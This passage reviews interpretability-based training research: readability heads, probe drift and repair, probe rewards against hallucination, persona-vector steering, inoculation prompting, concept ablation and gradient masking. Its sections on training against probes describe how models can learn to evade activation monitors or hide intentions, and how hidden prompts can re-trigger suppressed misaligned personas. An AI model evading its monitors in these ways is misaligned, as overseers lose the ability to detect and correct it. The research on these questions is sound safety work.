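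Dingeto also built a monitor that flags a claim when a confident probe contradicts it. On an ordinary network, the monitor never flagged a true claim, but it caught only 27 of 733 false claims about content that the activation could have held, because most of that content was too faint for the probes to read. RECAP raised the share of such claims that the monitor could check from 37 to 100 percent. This comparison used one kind of story and one training run per network.

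### Pythia-160M and the 512-word failure

Pythia-160M is a small language model with 160 million parameters. Dingeto continued its pretraining on 500 million tokens, with heads reading layer 6, and trained a control model without heads on the same text. In the table, the extra loss is how much higher the next-token loss is than the control's. "Balanced" means the head loss gives extra weight to the rare cases in which a word is present.

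| Chosen words | Head loss | w | Extra loss (nats) | AUC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

The balanced version with 64 words made them almost perfectly readable and raised perplexity by about 1 percent. That increase is uncertain because its 95 percent confidence interval, −0.015 to +0.034 nats, includes zero. With 512 words, perplexity rose by 15 to 22 percent, but that run also used a coefficient ten times as high, so the number of words may not account for the whole increase.

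The table omits a failed run that used 512 words and an unbalanced loss. The heads' training loss fell as expected, but the heads had learned to output "absent" every time, and a new probe showed that nothing had become readable.

Giving more weight to passages that contain a rare word keeps a head from achieving a low loss with a constant guess. If a word occurs in 1 percent of passages, a head that always gives it a probability of 1 percent, whatever the activation, has an average loss of only 0.056 nats. A developer who relied on that loss would wrongly report success, and Steerling-8B's low concept loss was weak evidence for the same reason. If the loss counts each passage with the word 100 times, the same guess has a loss of 4.6 nats, and no constant guess gets below about 1.4. To do better, the head has to distinguish passages that contain the word from those that don't.

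RECAP made only the words on the chosen list more readable than in the control. A more serious problem for safety is that the model may not use what it stores. When Dingeto replaced the activation at the position that the probe reads, the model's behaviour barely changed. A developer can therefore claim only that the chosen content is readable. An outsider with the weights can check that claim.

### Readable content and true explanations

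Making content readable to a probe improved the verbal explanations much less than the story experiments suggested. Dingeto trained verbalisers on Pythia-160M's activations and checked whether the words they reported as occurring in the passage were actually there. Across three RECAP models, 44 to 46 percent of the reported words were in the passage, compared with at most 6 percent for the controls. The verbalisers reported only 29 percent of the chosen words that were present, compared with 7 percent in the control.

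A new probe could read most of the missing information. When it identified the same share of the words present as the verbaliser did, about 80 percent of its picks were right. A stronger version of the autoencoder raised the verbaliser's accuracy on this measure to 57 percent, but neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap. Dingeto attributes the remaining gap to generating text. Some false wording still affected the reconstruction, so RECAP did not eliminate the private codes here as it had in the stories.

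An auditor would do better to treat the explanation as a list of claims and use the probe to check them. On the RECAP model, a new probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, against 0.823 on the control. Dingeto then made the test harder by editing false words into true explanations, picking words that kept the reconstruction score as high as possible. The probe's AUC was still 0.95 on the RECAP model but fell to 0.51 on the control, no better than chance. For words outside the chosen list, RECAP gave no advantage.

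### Probes go out of date

A probe can stop working even though the model still holds the information the probe was trained to detect. In Dingeto's experiments, probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three networks tested, because the networks now represented the information along different directions from the ones the probes read.

An affine map can correct this. The developer runs the old and new versions of the model on the same text, records both activations, and fits a matrix A and a vector b so that

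h old ≈ A × h new + b

Suppose a probe reads the first of two numbers in a model's representation, and an input used to produce (3, 1). After more training, the same input produces (1, 3), so the probe reads 1 instead of 3. A map that swaps the two numbers restores (3, 1), and the old probe then reads 3 again.

Fitting the map requires no labels, because it only has to match pairs of activations. About 7,000 pairs were enough to restore full performance in all nine cases that Dingeto tried, including those where he moved probes between separately trained networks. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so the network had also stretched and mixed some directions.

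These were small networks in the middle of training. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested the kind of updates companies make to finished models. He trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. He then updated the models but not the probes.

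Compressing the weights to fewer bits lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 percent of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43 percent, and LoRA fine-tuning of a compressed model did so in 54 percent. The drops were much smaller than those Dingeto found, probably because LoRA fine-tuning changes a finished model less than ordinary training changes a model early in training.

A small fall in AUC can still matter to someone running a monitor. Across all the updates, harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUC, but at a threshold that gives false alarms on 1 percent of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Probes for personal information failed most often, and refusal probes held up best, even when the fine-tuning concerned refusal. In a smaller set of tests, a map fitted without labels repaired all 111 probes that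 needed repair.

RECAP has a different durability problem, which no map can fix. Probes became less accurate when Dingeto fine-tuned his 64-word Pythia model on web text without the heads. He fitted new probes at each stage, so outdated probes can't explain the decline. The last column shows how often a probe could identify the listed word eight tokens back.

| Model | Further steps | AUC for the chosen words | Word identified |
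|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP, heads removed | 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 99% |
| RECAP, heads removed | 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 32% |
| RECAP, heads removed | 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 17% |
| RECAP, head loss every tenth step | 2,000 | 0.85–0.90 | 89% |
| Control | 2,000 | 0.77–0.79 | 14% |

Nearly three-quarters of the advantage in AUC disappeared within 250 steps of further training, or about 16 million tokens, a thirtieth of the text Dingeto had used to create it. Fresh text from the original training source reduced the advantage just as much, so the change of subject matter didn't cause the decline. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit, but a customer who fine-tunes a published model won't normally do that.

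Dingeto concludes that training readability in from the start is better than restoring it later, because readability took a long time to build up in his experiment. But he added the heads to Pythia-160M after its original pretraining had finished, so the experiment also shows that a developer can introduce readable content late, with extra training. He did not compare this model with one that had heads from the beginning.

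### Probe readings as rewards against hallucination

RECAP uses training to improve what probes can read. The company Goodfire instead uses probe readings to improve the model's behaviour, a method called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) applied it to hallucination in Gemma-3-12B, an open chat model with 12 billion parameters.

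Checking facts during reinforcement learning is expensive because a grader has to search for each claim, such as one about a historical figure, and training needs a huge number of these judgements. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, label claims in Gemma's long answers once, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels.

The system has four probes. One marks each factual claim in an answer, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. If that probability is high enough, the model must decide whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it. The other two probes score retractions and corrections, and their scores feed into the reward:

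reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma reads the text to judge whether a correction is legible and relevant. For example, a legible and relevant correction with a probe score of 0.8 receives a reward of 0.8, but an illegible one receives no reward, regardless of its probe score. In one example that Prasad and colleagues selected, the trained model credited the baseball player Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, then interrupted itself and corrected the number to seven.

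During training, the model writes a correction, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text, and the reward probes read the copy's activations. No gradient passes through the probes or the copy. The reward does not depend on the activations of the model being trained, so that model can change its reward only by changing the words it writes.

### A 58 percent reduction, mostly outside the weights

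RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58 percent on 999 held-out questions, but only part of this reduction came from the trained weights. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, the trained model avoided 10 on its own. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it prevented another 35, because later sentences no longer built on earlier mistakes. The corrections fixed 13 more. The system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each suspect claim and used the reward probes to help choose the best.

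The original model, before any reinforcement learning, already showed a reduction of about 31 percent with the same monitor and inserted corrections. Anyone who runs the trained weights without the probes gets the 10 percent reduction. Most of the headline figure therefore comes from post-hoc control, and training contributes less than the phrase "reinforcement learning from feature rewards" suggests.

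Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Goodfire's own article on *Features as Rewards* gives a cost of roughly $2,500 for all 360 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the $3,800 figure, but the saving is large either way.

The measured side effects were small. The MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and scores on the other nine benchmarks changed by a point or less. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't hallucinate less simply by saying less. With corrections inserted, the number of claims dropped to 59.1. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's in 50.9 percent. In rare cases, repeated corrections turned an answer into nonsense.

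These benchmarks test common sense, science, mathematics and general knowledge, but not refusal, flattery or moral judgement, so they could miss the kinds of side effect that were largest in SteeringSafety. Gemini labelled the probes' training data and also graded the results, so its systematic mistakes could count as improvements. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand to reduce this risk.

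The probes still worked as monitors after training. Run on the trained model's own activations, the monitoring probes detected 56 percent of the hallucinations, and 85 percent of the cases they flagged were correct. The model successfully corrected or retracted only 58 percent of the detected hallucinations, so it dealt directly with about a third of the total.

It is unclear how much the training weakened the monitor. The probe that judges claims had an AUC of 0.94 in validation, but that test used the original model's activations and claims that Gemini had already marked out, so the figures aren't comparable. The reward also didn't depend directly on this probe's score. The reward probes are a harder test, because the training optimised against them. Prasad and colleagues used them to select corrections, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained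 one. The success rates were almost the same, which is encouraging, though the result comes from a single run.

### The dispute over interpretability signals in training

Many safety researchers think nobody should train on signals like these. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls doing so "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argues that developers need some way to find out what a model is doing inside, and that a method stops being an independent check once training optimises against it. The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with them about the straightforward version of this training for language models.

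Training a model against a detector can produce a model that evades it. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), however, training reliably produced honest models when the penalty was strong enough and there was a limit on how far the model could depart from its original behaviour.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues for studying the technique. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that internal signals may capture things that outputs don't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was in training. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. He also doubts that interpretability is yet good enough to be the final check that its defenders want to protect. He doesn't recommend using the technique on frontier models now, and says he doesn't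 know whether that would do more good than harm.

Nanda's category includes sending gradients through a probe, using a probe's score as a reward without gradients, and altering activations during training, as with persona vectors. The objection is stronger against some of these methods than others. RECAP sends gradients through its heads, but like Sparse Concept Anchoring, it never penalises the model for representing a concept, so training creates no obvious pressure to hide the concept.

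Goodfire's main reply is that its design gives the model an easier way to earn reward than defeating the probe. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, accepts that naive training against a probe ruins the probe, but argues that a frozen copy avoids this. He also argues that developers should choose interventions that don't work against what the training data rewards. With hallucination, the model can earn its reward by correcting a false claim. McGrath reports that the approach kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

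*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that a probe's AUC for detecting harmful answers fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates when gradients passed through the probe. Using a reward computed from a frozen base model preserved the original probe's accuracy. After the gradient training, a new linear probe still reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86, so the model had kept most of the information that the original probe no longer detected.

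A commenter on Nanda's post points out that an ordinary reward model already works much like a probe on a network's last activation, and developers have trained against reward models for years. If a frozen copy with a probe on top is comparable, RLFR poses roughly the same risk to interpretability as standard training from human feedback. The frozen copy can still score a text wrongly, as any reward model can.

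Researchers agree less about probes that the developer keeps retraining. Nanda expects this to be more dangerous than using a fixed probe, because it might eventually produce a model that no probe can read. By contrast, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training against a fixed probe could leave harmful behaviour in place, whereas continually updating the probe improved safety and honesty, and new probes could still detect harmfulness afterwards. This doesn't rule out the failure that Nanda fears, which might take much longer training to appear.

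Byrnes defends a narrower exception. He thinks a system could safely learn from readings of its beliefs if the resulting reward changed only its desires, and he believes human compassion works roughly this way. A language model does not separate beliefs from desires, since the same weights store both. He adds that even a system that did separate them could fail in less direct ways.

The hardest objection for Goodfire is that if a developer trains on a deception probe and the probe then detects no deception, the developer needs a second detector to tell whether the model has become honest. That detector is useful only if the training hasn't affected it as well. Another commenter on Nanda's post fears that companies will skip this second check and assume that a profitable method is harmless until somebody proves otherwise.

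McGrath proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while tests before release can be slow and thorough. He concedes that the proposal is hypothetical and would need extensive testing before use on a frontier model. The two sets may also share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, in which case training that makes one set unreliable could do the same to the other. RLFR doesn't settle this, because its hallucination probes passed a test in which Gemini could check the model's claims on the web, whereas a web search can't show whether a model is hiding its intentions.

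## The same steering vector used during and after training

Goodfire's result on hallucination combined changed weights with corrections at run time, which makes it hard to compare control during training with control afterwards. Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for character traits such as sycophancy, allow a closer comparison. A developer can subtract a persona vector from the activations after fine-tuning, or add the same vector during fine-tuning and remove it once fine-tuning ends, which is called preventative steering.

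### From a description of a trait to a vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method for computing a trait's steering vector from only the trait's name and description. A language model writes questions likely to bring out the trait, along with pairs of opposing system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), such as one that asks for evil answers and one that asks for helpful ones. The model under study answers each question under both prompts, and a judge model scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that keeps a pair of answers only if the one given under the trait prompt scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. The vector for each layer is the usual difference between two averages, but taken over the model's own answers instead of the prompts.

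Anthropic's experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Further tests covered politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Adding a trait's vector to a running model made the model show that trait, so the vectors affect behaviour as well as tracking it.

### Why adding a trait can keep the weights from learning it

Suppose that harmful training text is easiest to predict when an activation's component along the evil direction is 5, and that the original model produces 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 5, and the model still produces 5 in later conversations. If the developer adds 4 with a steering vector during fine-tuning, the total is already 5, so training doesn't push the weights to produce more. When she removes the vector, the component returns to 1. If she adds 6 instead, the total is 7, and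 training changes the weights until they produce −1.

Subtracting 4 from the ordinarily fine-tuned model would also give 1, so this example alone favours neither method. However, steering after training has to subtract the vector for as long as the model is in use, which also disturbs activations where that component serves a harmless purpose. A model trained with preventative steering runs without any intervention, and anyone who copies its weights gets the result of the protected training.

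### Anthropic's results and a reader's objection

To test both uses, Anthropic's researchers built fine-tuning datasets that induce the three traits. One contained only wrong answers to school mathematics problems, but training on it made the models more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. This spread from a narrow fault to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

Subtracting the vectors after training reversed the changes but lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering, which uses the same vectors during training, also limited the traits, and Anthropic reported little or no loss on MMLU.

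One reader questioned that last claim. By the reader's estimate, a steering strength of 1.0 reduced the evil score from about 90 to 50 but also reduced MMLU from about 58 to 50 percent. Judging by the starting score, this was probably the Llama model. When another reader asked about harmless training data, the researchers replied with a small trial using correct medical advice and the evil vector at a strength of 3.0. MMLU was 72.4 before fine-tuning, 72.3 after fine-tuning with preventative steering and 68.8 after fine-tuning without it. This result is reassuring about harmless data but doesn't answer the first reader's objection.

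In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) applied sycophancy and hallucination vectors at strengths from 0 to 3 to Qwen2.5-14B and the two models Anthropic had used, one of them Llama. For each model and trait, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across these strengths. They steered only one layer and did not test the evil vector, so MMLU could fall further in other settings.

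### Learning 1,000 new facts

In a follow-up, Anthropic's researchers tried to teach Qwen2.5-7B new facts without making it invent others. Fine-tuning a model on recent facts trains it to state things that its earlier training doesn't support. That earlier training also gives it little basis for distinguishing new true facts from invented ones, so fine-tuning could teach it to make unsupported statements in general.

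The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 facts about events after the model's training data ended, then rephrase each as 20 short conversations. They tested recall with another rephrasing and measured hallucination with ten answers to each of 20 other questions. The original model got about 6 percent of the facts right because it could infer some from earlier events.

| Version | Steering strength | Hallucination score | New facts correct |
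|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | About 20 | 6% |
| Fine-tuned | – | Above the original | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered | 2.0 | About 20 | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 1.25 | About 20 | 79% |

Preventative steering preserved 84 percent of the gain in accuracy, compared with 36 percent for later steering. Later steering also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while preventative steering largely preserved them. Later steering probably lost more of the accuracy gain because the fine-tuned model recalled its new facts partly through the same shift in activations that made it hallucinate, so subtracting the vector reduced both recall and hallucination.

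The comparison is fairly well controlled. Both methods used the same model, facts and trait, and both acted on all layers. The researchers compared them at strengths that brought hallucination back to the same level. Comparing them at equal strengths would have shown little, because a vector has a different effect when the weights can adapt to it during training than when it is added afterwards.

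But this comparison covers two ways of handling one fine-tuning run, and controlling representations during pretraining might work differently. Qwen had finished pretraining and already encoded hallucination as a direction; otherwise there would have been no vector to add. Steering after training was also a harder task, because it had to repair damage that preventative steering was meant to avoid. It subtracted a fixed vector, without the conditions or caps that reduce the side effects of steering elsewhere. A developer who discovers the unwanted trait only after fine-tuning can't use preventative steering without training the model again.

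### Harmless data, and what happened to refusal

A developer may not know whether her data will induce a trait, so the researchers also tried preventative steering on correct medical advice and on answers Qwen wrote itself. Neither dataset induced the traits without steering. With steering, evil stayed near zero, MMLU scores hardly changed, and sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero. The drop in sycophancy and hallucination fits the example in which the developer adds 6, because the weights compensate for more of the trait than the data contained.

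MMLU is a poor test for the side effects that matter most for safety, as SteeringSafety showed for steering after training. Tang and colleagues therefore measured refusal. The table shows how often the harmful requests in HarmBench succeeded after fine-tuning on data that induced the trait, both without steering and with steering at a strength of 3. The last column gives the trait score, as a percentage, at a strength of 3. Without steering, the trait scores were between 89 and 100.

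| Trait | Model | Harmful requests that succeed | Trait score after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 22% | 95 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 4% | 77 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91% → 6% | 70 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 12% | 28 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 60 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 76 |

Steering against hallucination changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination. Refusal improved, but the hallucination data seems to have damaged it earlier, and preventative steering may mostly have undone that damage. For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results. On Qwen2.5-14B, success on HarmBench stayed the same, while the share of unsafe requests that the model answered on XSTest rose from 42 to 59 percent. Each result comes from a single training run.

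The remaining hallucination is also much higher than in the fact-learning experiment. Tang and colleagues steered one layer and trained on data chosen to induce hallucination, both of which would make the task harder. They also tested later steering, but on the original models, which had no damage to repair, so their results don't show which method works better.

### Inoculation prompting does something similar with words

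Inoculation prompting supplies the unwanted trait through an instruction. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the harmful examples, then leaves it out when the model is in use. If the prompt already makes the harmful answers likely, training on them changes the weights less. Two groups published the method in 2025 under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found that prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training left less of it afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found no significant effect on MMLU scores compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

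*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, where the developer wants none, and to questions in the field of the training data. Kaczér and colleagues count it in a method's favour if the model still learns the narrow task, because a method that prevents learning would also prevent misalignment.

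| Training data | General: no defence | General: preventative steering | General: inoculation prompt | In the field: no defence | In the field: preventative steering | In the field: inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 16.5 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 18.1 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.5 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 14.7 |

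Preventative steering reduced general misalignment by an average of 96.6 percent, compared with about 42 percent for the inoculation prompt, though the prompt worked better on a 32-billion-parameter model. But preventative steering also kept the model from learning much of three of the four narrow tasks. Mixing in 5 percent of selected harmless examples reduced general misalignment nearly as well (by 94.3 percent) without preventing that learning, and it requires no access to activations.

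Preventative steering did no damage on harmless supervised tasks, such as questions in Faroese, but it did in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66 to 91 percent. With the evil vector added at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66 percent, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38 percent. An inoculation prompt did no harm. Steering probably did harm because in reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it writes itself, and here it wrote them while steered towards evil.

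### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

A model trained with an inoculation prompt can learn to limit its bad behavior to contexts that contain that prompt or something like it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers to questions in the training format. Of ten models trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven gave the name in at most 1 percent of answers when tested without a system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 percent, and even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at substantial rates.

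Repairing a model with more training had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. The model then passed the standard tests, but when a system prompt asked it to format answers as Python code, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if it produces activations similar to those the inoculation prompt produced. Similar wording doesn't fully predict which prompts act as triggers. A developer could use the similarity in activations to search for triggers that don't look suspicious.

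Preventative steering puts no unusual words into the training text, which might leave fewer triggers of this kind. In a separate comparison on several fine-tuning tasks, models trained with it mostly showed less conditional bad behaviour than inoculated models. The evidence on misalignment was weak, because it came from only eight questions and even the undefended models rarely misbehaved.

Preventative steering can look much more effective than it is when the test uses a different system prompt from the training data. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on evil answers under one system prompt, with and without preventative steering, and scored the resulting models for evil from 0 to 100. The model trained with steering scored 33.3 under the training prompt but only 4.8 under Qwen's default prompt. The same change of prompt lowered the other model's score by only 6.7 points.

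### How the two methods change the training signal

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat both methods as ways of "explaining away" a trait. Their starting point is a standard result about training with a reward r and a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model:

log P after training = log P before training + r/β + constant

Suppose that part of the reward favours flattery and would triple the odds of a flattering answer. If a steering vector or a prompt has already tripled those odds, that part of the reward won't change the weights. Conversely, steering against a trait during training should build more of it into the weights, which is useful if the trait is a good one. The calculation assumes that the reward splits into independent parts, one for each concept.

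This explanation seems incomplete, because it implies that both methods should make the harmful text easier to predict, and Grant and colleagues found that only inoculation prompting clearly did. Before training, Qwen's loss on evil answers was 3.70 nats. Inoculation prompts lowered it to 3.36, but the evil vector at a strength of 2 raised it to 3.97, about as much as a random vector of the same length did. The evil vector lowered the loss only at strengths of up to 1, but it protected the model better at higher strengths. The evil score after training was 92 without a defence, 63 at a strength of 1, 33 at 2 and 3 at 9.

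The gradient shows what happens at the higher strengths. Grant and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the evil vector and the direction in which training would move each activation, which is positive when training strengthens the trait. The average was 0.012 without a defence. Inoculation prompts nearly removed this push towards evil, lowering the average to 0.002, and preventative steering reversed it, with an average of −0.021.

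These two measurements are connected. If the developer adds εv to the activation at every token t, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σₜ (∇L at token t)·v

where L is the total loss. The loss is lowest at the strength where the push along v changes sign. In the earlier example, this happens when the developer adds 4. Adding 6 raises the loss because the activation overshoots, and training responds by pushing the weights the other way.

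This helps explain why preventative steering worked better than inoculation prompting on models that were already evil. Grant and colleagues took a model with an evil score of 91.7 and continued training it on evil data. Preventative steering left its score 61 points lower than undefended training did. Inoculation with a set of three alternating prompts lowered it by only 0.7 points. A single fixed prompt worked somewhat better on a mildly evil model, but still much worse than the vector.

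To check that the push along the evil direction matters, the researchers altered it directly during one epoch (one pass through the data), without steering. Forcing it to point away from evil reduced the final score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards evil while training on normal data raised the score from 0 to 97.7. But removing the push only reduced the score from 90.0 to 89.6, and inoculation prompting still worked when the push was removed. The reversed push therefore explains part of how preventative steering works, but very little of how inoculation prompting works.

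Both methods can also block harmless learning. In one test, the evil training answers were all in capital letters, so a selective defence would let the model learn to write in capitals without becoming evil.

| Defence | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 99% |
| Preventative steering, strength 1 | 61 | 97% |
| Preventative steering, strength 2 | 33 | 58% |
| Preventative steering, strength 3 | 18 | 12% |
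| Preventative steering, strength 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Inoculation, three alternating prompts | 33 | 50% |
| Inoculation, one fixed prompt | 2 | 2% |

Nearly complete protection also prevented the model from learning the capitals. The loss of new facts in the follow-up experiment was similar but much smaller.

Neither method was consistently stronger. On Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 0.9 after inoculation prompting and 55.8 after preventative steering, at strengths matched as closely as possible for their effect on capitals. Preventative steering also lowered the hallucination score on Qwen2.5-7B only from 99 to 86. The gradient had shifted strongly in that case, so measuring the shift before training is useful but doesn't guarantee that preventative steering will work.

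### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, hides an unwanted concept during training instead of supplying it. The developer first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and compares activations from before and after. She breaks the differences into their main directions, or uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and marks the unwanted ones. Finally, the developer fine-tunes again from the original model, projecting those directions out of the activations:

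h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the unwanted directions, expressed as orthogonal unit vectors. Later layers receive nothing along these directions, so changing the weights' output along them can't reduce the loss, and the gradient along them is zero. The developer removes the projection when training ends.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold on the two models tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. The version that uses sparse autoencoders requires training one for each model and having people interpret its features. The projection probably matters more than the missing gradient, since removing the gradient along the evil vector had almost no effect in Grant and colleagues' experiment. CAFT also covers several directions, which leaves the network fewer ways to learn the trait.

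*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with preventative steering and inoculation prompting in nine setups that each taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the aim was for Qwen2.5-7B to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Averaged over the nine setups, preventative steering and inoculation prompting both offered better trade-offs than CAFT.

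This is weak evidence against CAFT. Riché and colleagues changed the original method by taking CAFT's directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait. For the other two methods, they chose the best of three variants in four setups. The confidence intervals were also wide. The results were clearer in three setups where no prompt could reliably produce the unwanted trait, for example because the model refused to write hate speech. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these setups, while preventative steering worked in two of the three.

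Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the vector with a LoRA adapter trained to show the unwanted trait. The developer attaches the frozen adapter during fine-tuning and then discards it. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering, but the model also learned less of the wanted trait. In three setups, it left none of the unexpected triggers that inoculation prompting left.

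### A second round of harmful fine-tuning

In these experiments, the vector was added while the model trained on the harmful data and removed before testing. The model finished training with less of the trait, but this doesn't show that it would resist the same data later without the vector. Anthropic's comparison of preventative steering to a vaccine is therefore inexact, since a vaccine protects people after they have received it.

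There is little reason to expect preventative steering to make a model much more resistant to later training on harmful data. If the steering works as intended, the weights still produce a component of about 1 along the evil direction, as they did in the original model, which learned the trait easily. Stronger steering may add some resistance. After Grant and colleagues trained their protected model at a strength of 2, its activations lay further from evil than the original model's, so harmful data would have to move them further, though it still could.

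Another defence provides similar evidence. While training a model on harmful data, a developer can penalise the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's. This suppresses emergent misalignment, but Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which the misalignment appeared after a small amount of further training without the penalty. Preventative steering acts on one direction instead of on all the model's predictions, so its protection might be more durable or less. A direct test would be to fine-tune a protected model and the original on the same harmful data, without the vector, and count how many examples it takes for the trait to appear in each.

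## Removing a body of knowledge: built-in separation or later unlearning

Researchers have tested how thoroughly a subject was removed from a model by training the model on that subject again and counting how much text it takes to bring the knowledge back. A developer who doesn't want a model to know about dangerous biology can keep biology in a separate part of the network during training, filter it out of the training text, or train the finished model to lose it. Each approach can produce a model that does badly on a biology exam, but the knowledge returns much faster after some approaches than after others.

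### Reserving part of the network

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The developer reserves a small part of every layer for a subject she may want to remove. In the largest experiment, the reserved part of each layer was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units (the intermediate numbers a feed-forward block computes). A classifier then sorts the training text into three groups.

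| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that training may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | All except the reserved weights, which are set to zero | Other weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The network can still predict the second group of text because it was trained to do so without those weights. This resembles removing red's dimension from the colour network, except that here the developer reserves weights and lets training determine the directions.

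### Where to block the gradient

SGTM is a variant of gradient routing. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as a way to control which data changes which part of a network. Training works backwards from the loss, passing gradients from later layers to earlier ones. The original method blocks some of those gradients at the activations of a few layers. SGTM lets every gradient through and then discards the updates to weights that the text isn't allowed to change.

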